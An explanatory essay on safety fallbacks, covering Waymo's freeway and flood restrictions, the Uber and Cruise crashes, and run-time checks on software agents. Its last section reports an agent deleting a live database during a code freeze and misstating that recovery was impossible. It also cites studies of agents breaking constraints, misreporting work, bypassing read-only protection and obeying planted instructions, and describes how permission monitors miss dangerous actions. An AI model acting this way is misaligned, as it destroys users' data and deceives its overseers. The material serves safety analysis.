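Waymo's final remedy for the flood problem remained unclear. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls Waymo's response to the San Antonio incident a software update, but the recall filing lists only weather controls and map changes. On further software safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' November article reports only that Waymo had been working on them in May. Seven months after the first incident, Waymo apparently still relied mainly on keeping its cars away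 from floods.

### Driving into construction zones

Flooded roads are rare, but freeway construction is routine, and crews often put up signs and cones for a single night. The dates in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, and from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which summarises the later recall, 26E086.

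| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again on 19 May |
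| 16 to 29 June | Cars received new software | Began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars entered closed lanes in 11 incidents | Withdrew from all US freeways after California's ban of 11 November |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles | Kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy |

The Phoenix cars had missed signs for closures that highway authorities had planned. Waymo's first set of measures included better awareness of such closures. According to the filing, the Bay Area cars may instead have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or done both.

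A car's rules conflict when it crosses a line of cones to avoid another hazard, as they did when NASA's drone had to choose between a building and a crowd. Waymo's June software gave construction zones a higher priority. But no fixed ranking is right every time. For example, a car that never enters a coned-off lane might hit a stopped lorry even though the closed lane beside it is empty.

The new software was also meant to recognise construction zones better and to slow the car down when it might already be in one. Slowing down matters because the cars had been driving through the zones at speed. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up even though there were construction signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car until it left the freeway. Waymo also changed its operations to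 identify planned closures better and to give remote staff more ways to help a car inside a construction zone.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. KGO's *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reported that passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami could not take freeway trips, including rides to the airport, during the second restriction.

Waymo says its return to freeways began on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the new software. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return in Phoenix to 29 July. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove without passengers for the first month.

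### The autumn incidents and California's ban

The new software did not end the incursions. Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

The DMV and Waymo give different dates for the best-known cases. A DMV spokesman said three cars drove into a construction zone on US Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If the Burlingame cars are the three that Waymo dates to 9 November, one of the dates is wrong. Otherwise, more cars entered closed lanes four days later.

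Waymo responded more slowly in the autumn than it had in May, when it restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. The autumn incidents began in October, but Waymo announced its nationwide withdrawal only after California had banned its cars.

The incident on 6 November exposed a gap in the June software. Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were holding back traffic while crews cleared debris. A Waymo car sped past the waiting traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. According to the federal filing, the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. There was no construction zone at the scene, so that improvement may not have applied. A better map of planned closures would not have helped either, because this closure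 was unplanned.

The DMV issued its ban on 11 November and announced it six days later. The ban covers commercial service and testing without a human driver on every freeway in the state. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment are present in the zones. It also noted that the latest incidents happened after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures.

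The rules adopted in April gave the DMV the power to impose such targeted restrictions. It can shrink a fleet, limit the places, road types, weather or hours in which the cars operate, or require a human test driver on board. A restriction can take effect immediately if the DMV finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

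This gives the state an alternative to suspending a company's whole permit, which it did to the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. A full suspension would also have removed Waymo from ordinary streets, where the DMV had not found an imminent hazard. The narrower ban let Waymo continue a service that provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for the closed lanes and a second recall for police directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It had not finished a remedy for the closed lanes.

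### Evidence for lifting a restriction

In the June recall filing, Waymo describes what the new software should do but gives no test results. It doesn't state how many construction zones the cars had passed with it, how often they had made mistakes or what error rate the company would accept. Waymo may have had such results, but the only justification it published for returning to freeways was a description of the changes.

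An earlier recall shows why a description of a fix is not enough to establish that it works. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The vehicles had already received an update when the recall report was filed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Reuters reported, in a Straits Times article on the new recalls, that NHTSA had since opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo announced that the remedy was in place.

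The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the error is. Suppose a car wrongly enters 1 in every 1,000 closures it meets. It would have about a 37 percent chance of handling 1,000 closures without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and about a 5 percent chance of handling 3,000. A clean record over 3,000 closures would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true error rate was below 1 in 1,000.

The calculation works only if the closures differ. Waymo cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, as seven of them did on 18 May. Observing 1,000 cars pass one well-marked construction site provides little information about a site with widely spaced cones, a missing sign or a police car instead of a barrier. The number of different closures is therefore a better measure than the number of cars or miles.

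In California, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must normally test for at least 25,000 miles in the intended domain. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in 2025. At that rate, the fleet covers 25,000 miles in about two hours, perhaps without encountering any unusual closures.

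To get a restriction like the November ban lifted, Waymo has to submit data on how it has corrected the problems. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, and there is no minimum mileage. According to CBS News, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This requirement is broader than the problem in the June recall and would cover the traffic stop on Interstate 280. But the DMV has not published a required number of tests or an acceptable error rate, so nobody outside the department can tell how close Waymo is to meeting it.

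Waymo can collect the evidence without putting driverless cars back on freeways. It told CBS News it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Each time a specialist has to keep a car out of a closed lane, the company can count a failure without exposing anyone to an unsupervised car. The tests would need to include temporary closures and police operations as well as planned roadworks. If the results differ across these situations, the DMV could lift the ban in stages, for instance by first allowing freeway driving when crews rarely work.

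### Waymo's safety record

Waymo stresses that the autumn freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the danger is low. Even if one such incident in ten injured someone, there would be about a 31 percent chance of no injuries in 11 incidents.

Waymo also cites its overall record, reporting in 2025 that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operated. NPR notes that independent analyses by *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported the claim that Waymo's cars were safer. By September 2026, Waymo was reporting 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

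The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Raw crash counts make the company look worse. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November. But Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi business, and the count doesn't show who caused the crashes.

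Waymo's average crash rate could be far lower than that of human drivers even if its cars were much more likely to crash near construction workers. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a closed freeway lane, and that a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Those miles would raise the car's overall crash rate by only about 1 percent.

The record also comes from a fleet that avoids many conditions it can't handle. It is evidence that the cars are safe within those restrictions, but it can't show what would happen if Waymo removed them.

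### Harm from stopping

Keeping robotaxis off the road also creates safety risks. If Waymo's 91 percent figure applied to every trip, a passenger who switched to a human driver would face about 11 times the risk of a serious crash per mile. The difference could be much smaller in a flood or near a closed lane, or human drivers could be safer there. But on an ordinary dry day, a ban on all freeway driving also stops trips the cars would probably have completed safely.

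These are false interventions, and they make trips longer and more expensive for passengers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the pause could change routes, journey times and how Waymo's prices compare with those of Uber or Lyft. Detours also add miles on city streets, where cars encounter more pedestrians and junctions.

Stopping a car that is already on the road can cause more immediate harm. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets and made the congestion worse. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) describes a similar blockage after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when some cars ran out of charge in the traffic and stopped in the middle of the road. Waymo's staff and the local authorities, particularly the fire department, took hours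 to reach the cars and clear them.

One stopped car may only be a nuisance, but a whole fleet can stop at once, because a power cut or flood affects many cars and identical software makes them respond alike. The problem is not unique to Waymo. Semafor reports that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April 2026. Engineers can miss this danger if they test one car's fallback on an empty street.

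Restricting service before a storm prevents most blocked junctions, because the cars are already parked. Waymo gave this as a reason for its pause on 23 November, saying it would help keep roads clear for emergency crews. Restrictions that depend on a late warning have the opposite effect, because they stop the service when cars are already in floodwater and traffic.

California's new rules make these drawbacks easier to measure. Robotaxi companies must send the DMV a quarterly summary of cases in which their vehicles became immobilised, in addition to reporting crashes and miles driven.

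## Two crashes in which the safety response failed

Waymo restricted its cars to keep them away from danger, but when a collision is imminent or has just happened, the outcome depends on how the car responds in the next few seconds. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car held back its emergency braking and killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a woman, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Investigators found no malfunction that contributed to either crash. Each car responded as designed to the situation its software had identified.

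### Five seconds of changing classifications

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March it was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with an operator supervising from the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

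| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
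| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | The operator takes the wheel |

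The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 ft away, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or, if it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, predicted that she would travel along the lane.

The software also didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. Uber knew that people crossed there. Its operators occasionally encountered them, and the company had trained operators for this hazard but hadn't prepared its software for it.

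### A veto on emergency braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. (On that road the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s².) In an emergency, the car followed three rules:

1. Suppress braking for one second while the software verifies the hazard and calculates another path, or the operator takes over. The car gives the operator no alert at this point.
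2. If the hazard remains and braking within the limits can still prevent a collision, brake as hard as the limits allow.
3. If it can't, sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could trigger extreme manoeuvres. A short pause gives such alarms time to disappear. The delay in effect blocked emergency braking while it lasted, leaving the operator as the fallback.

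Together, these rules almost ruled out hard braking in an emergency. If preventing a collision already takes more braking than the limits allow, it will take more still after the car has travelled another 19 m. The second rule could therefore apply only if the obstacle moved or the software changed its prediction.

The third rule ignored the fact that braking can make a collision less severe even if it can't prevent it. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the woman and already slowing gently for a planned turn. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, gives these results:

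| Response from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits at the time | About 31 mph |
| Brake at once, letting braking build up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later | About 22 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed by about 8 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up had about as large an effect.

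### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them.

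Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

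That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

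Uber had made inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras on its operators but rarely checked what they were doing. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. This kind of routine makes it harder to stay alert, so the operator and the software were not independent safeguards.

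The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action could be reasonable in an experimental system. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, and had switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

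### Why most alarms are false

Uber's fear of false alarms had a statistical basis. Suppose that a fleet's software assesses a million possible hazards, of which 100 are true emergencies, and that the designers can choose between three alarm thresholds. The numbers are invented, as is the assumption that every missed emergency injures one person. The last two columns give total injuries, depending on how often braking for a false alarm injures someone, for instance in a rear-end collision.

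| Threshold | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Injuries if 1 in 500 false alarms injures someone | Injuries if 1 in 50 does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 3 | 21 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 | 12 |
| Strict | 60 | 10 | 86% | 40 | 40 |

The sensitive setting mistakes only 1 in 1,000 harmless objects for emergencies, but 91 percent of its alarms are false because harmless objects outnumber emergencies by about 10,000 to one. It is still the best choice if false alarms rarely hurt anyone. If they are ten times as dangerous, the medium setting is better. To choose a threshold, designers therefore need to know how much harm each kind of error does as well as the share of alarms that are false.

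Cruise's cars provide some evidence about the harm from unnecessary braking. In August 2024 the company recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis because they could brake unexpectedly, for example when they wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind. Cruise disagreed that the recall was necessary but carried it out to resolve a US investigation, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Automotive Report's *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of General Motors' Cruise* says regulators analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes with four injuries.

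That is about one injury for every 1,900 hard stops. This rate is only a rough guide to the danger of false alarms, because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as how hard the car braked, not by whether the braking was appropriate. Rear-end collisions could also be more dangerous at the speeds Uber was testing. Still, the figure suggests that the designers' concern was legitimate, and that designers should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real emergency.

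Designers can also reduce both kinds of error by improving detection. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Uber also phased out the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These solutions suggest that the technical conflict had been a weak reason for disabling that braking.

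When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited its cars to 25 mph and put a second person back in each one. Braking from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance needed from 45 mph, so a slower car can wait for better evidence before braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it was testing on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the same settings would work at 45 mph on other roads.

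### A robotaxi that stopped and drove on

The Cruise crash happened on 2 October 2023 at about 9:29 p.m. A woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi carrying no passengers. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. This timeline comes from the redacted version of Exponent's analysis published in Cruise (2024).

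| Time relative to the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 s before | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hit the woman in the next lane |
| 0.78 s before | 18.4 mph | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 ft ahead |
| 0.25 s before | 19.1 mph | The software commanded the car to brake and steer |
| Impact | 18.6 mph | The car hit her, and its left front wheel then ran over her |
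| 1.78 s after | 0 mph | The car stopped |
| 1.83 s after | Starting to move | The car began to pull over |
| 5.8 s after | Not given | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggered another stop |
| 8.8 s after | 0 mph | The car came to rest about 20 ft further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph as it dragged her. It might have continued for up to 100 ft if the mismatch hadn't stopped it, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

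Exponent disagrees with Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, about the first impact. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, but calculates that the robotaxi could have by braking no later than the moment the woman landed in its lane. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had earlier warning, because it was tracking the woman when she stopped in front of the Nissan and its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. The robotaxi's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path.

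### A fallback for the wrong collision

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise's software therefore either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, but pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car.

The software used the object's last tracked position to determine where on the car the impact occurred. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The relevant sensors could detect only one raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, which required the car to pull over. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

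A second error kept the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the place where the car had stopped and looked for another.

Exponent explains that after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Classifying the woman correctly would therefore not have helped at this stage. This cautious rule didn't protect her because the software had the location wrong.

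The car had evidence against a side impact. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and a wheel lost traction because her body resisted the movement. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't identify or track them. A malfunction check that compared wheel speeds finally ended the manoeuvre. It couldn't detect that a person was under the car, but like the factory robot's rule for unexpected changes in weight, it responded to an effect without having to identify the cause.

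The car paused for only about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the staff's permission to move, because it had probably just hit someone and lost track of that person.

A simple calculation supports making the car wait. Suppose dragging a person does 1,000 times as much harm (an invented figure) as blocking a lane while someone checks the cameras. Pulling over immediately is justified only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. When a car has just hit a pedestrian-sized object and can no longer locate it, there isn't enough evidence to put the chance that low. The threshold would be higher on a fast road, where a stopped car is in serious danger.

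### The recall and its remedy

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 driving systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The company found this by reviewing past driving data and running extensive simulations for about three weeks after the crash. Running similar simulations earlier could have revealed the problem before it injured anyone.

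Cruise responded with a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in the test cars that still had human supervisors, and committed to installing it in the driverless cars before they returned to service. The filing doesn't describe how the new software locates an impact or what it does when the evidence is unclear, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the update fixed the weakness in general or only for this kind of collision.

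Cruise also left the dragging out of two crash reports to regulators, which was part of the reason NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company. Such omissions make it harder for regulators to recognise a dangerous fallback and require a better one.

### Rules for fallback manoeuvres

A fallback is meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition." Koopman warns that the name is misleading, because the industry's standard definition is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

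Early US rules set few requirements for these manoeuvres. Federal guidance from 2017, as described by the NTSB, listed fallbacks and behaviour after a crash among 12 safety topics, but companies didn't have to follow it. In March 2018 Arizona began requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. The state had no process for verifying these statements, and Uber didn't have to submit one because its car had an operator. Arizona's definition of that condition also covered only failures of the driving system, whereas the Cruise car was able to drag someone because its system was still working.

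The United Nations has since drawn up broader requirements. Its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two parallel sets, a UN Regulation for approving vehicles and Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the second requires manufacturers to:

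- run a safety management system
- test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- present a safety case that it can perform the whole driving task safely
- monitor vehicles in service and report on their safety.

The UN Regulation contains specific fallback requirements, which the forum amended in its final edits in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect in January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement oppose it.

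A safety case could expose the kind of assumption that failed in San Francisco. To justify pulling over after a side impact, a manufacturer would need evidence that the car can tell a side impact from a frontal one, even when the person is lying on the road and partly hidden from the sensors. If tests showed that it can't, the manufacturer could program the car to stay where it is until someone has checked. This works only if someone thinks to test that case and an assessor asks for the results. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

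## Software agents: checking each command before it runs

A language model can act on a computer if another program runs the commands it writes. The program returns each command's output to the model, which then writes the next command, until the task is finished. Software agents that work this way edit code, query databases and manage servers.

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco had to respond within seconds. A software agent can usually wait, so a run-time check can spend several seconds on a command or ask a person, and blocking a command rarely does harm by itself. The harder problem is telling which commands are dangerous. The same command to delete a folder may do what the user wanted or destroy the only copy of their work.

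### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent then wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

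The freeze was apparently an instruction to the agent that didn't block its commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that development databases would be automatically separated from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. Both are scope restrictions, and they protect the live database even if the agent misreads or ignores an instruction.

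### Misread requests and planted instructions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and sorted the 16,118 episodes by type, with some belonging to more than one.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
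| --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |

About 90 percent of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, rather than causing irreversible damage. That figure is approximate because severity was the hardest thing to judge. The model's severity labels matched human experts' labels only 64 percent of the time. The study also leaves out any damage that the developer didn't mention to the agent.

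In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how often agents act without being asked. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one, simulating both the user and the computer. In one test the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 made changes anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session the user asked how feasible a change was, and the agent replied that it had already made the change.

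In another test the agents had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. They tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Lim and Neo then added a written project rule against doing so. Two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. A written rule can therefore prevent most of these errors, but developers can't rely on it as they could on a check that blocks the command.

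Agents also read web pages, files and messages, and a stranger can plant instructions in any of them. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Without a run-time check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the planted instructions in 19 percent of attempts, compared with an average of 0.09 percent for Anthropic's latest models. The test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions.

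### A rule for deletion commands

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing run-time checks on agents. Each rule has three main parts:

- **Trigger:** the event that makes the system consult the rule, such as the agent being about to run code.
- **Check:** one or more conditions, all of which must be true for the rule to apply.
- **Enforce:** the response. The system can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider.

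A rule for deletion commands could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger
    PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
    !is_in_scratch_folder
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

`PythonREPL` is the event of running Python code, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the agent proposes to delete temporary files from a scratch folder, the second condition is false and the command runs. If it proposes to delete anything else, both conditions are true and the agent has to wait for the user's approval. A gentler version could move the files to a recycling folder, which would modify the action rather than veto it.

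*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the kind of mistake this rule could prevent. An agent that needs to free disk space finds a folder called `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups still being made, but the folder holds the database's only restore points. Ordinary access controls allow the deletion because the agent has permission and the command is correctly written. The deletion rule would pause the command without having to detect the misunderstanding.

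A developer has to write each condition as a short program. For example, `is_destructive_cmd` might search the agent's code for `rm`, the standard deletion command on many systems. But Python has its own functions for deleting files, and databases have commands that delete whole tables. An agent could use any of these in ordinary work, and the rule would apply only if the developer had included them in the check.

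### AgentSpec's test results

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a code-writing agent, a household robot agent and the Apollo driving software. They wrote one set of rules by hand and had OpenAI's o1 language model write another.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 | Time to evaluate the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Flagged 87% of risky cases | 2.83 ms |
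| Household robot | Prevented every hazardous task | Caught 71% of hazards | 1.11 ms |
| Driving | Prevented violations in all 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 | Not given |

The delay is negligible, since the code agent took an average of 25 seconds per task and the robot agent about 10 seconds.

The code agent received 750 risky instructions and wrote programs for 422 of them. In two of the 25 risk categories, none of the 58 programs contained the risk. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364 programs, or 91 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and found 58 of them harmless, so about one intervention in six was false. The test provides no evidence about deletion rules, because the agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files.

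Without rules, the robot agent carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. One rule, which covered 96 of the 250 risky cases, let the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of suitable ones, such as houseplants. With the rules in place, the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so a hazard that nobody had described would be a harder test.

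Some of the rules that o1 wrote were too narrow or too broad. A rule to protect configuration files covered only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants. A 30 km/h limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

### A second model as the check

A fixed condition can detect a deletion but not whether the user wanted it. Users can judge that themselves, but they stop paying attention when they have to approve command after command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97 percent of its permission requests.

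Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second language model that replaces most requests for the user's approval. Reading and searching need no approval, and neither do edits to files inside the project, which users can review later through version control. The second model checks everything else, including commands that could delete a database. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the output of earlier commands, which could contain planted instructions.

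The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about the commands the first flagged and makes the final decision.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

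The second stage removes about 95 percent of false interventions but roughly triples missed interventions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's history.

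Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, writing 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the target, extent or risk of the work open. The check missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it examined and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Including the file edits it never examined, it let through 81.0 percent of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17 percent to the different tasks, so a miss rate measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate on another.

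Anthropic has since improved the check and made it the default for many users. The August 2026 results compare it with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent) and the check stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests. They had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how careful people are. But they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, which suggests that adding a tired human reviewer would help very little.

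The check also gave some protection against planted instructions. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced the success rate of these attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 to 5.8 percent. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's models succeeded with auto mode on, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 had succeeded without it, so we can learn little from this test about how much protection auto mode added.

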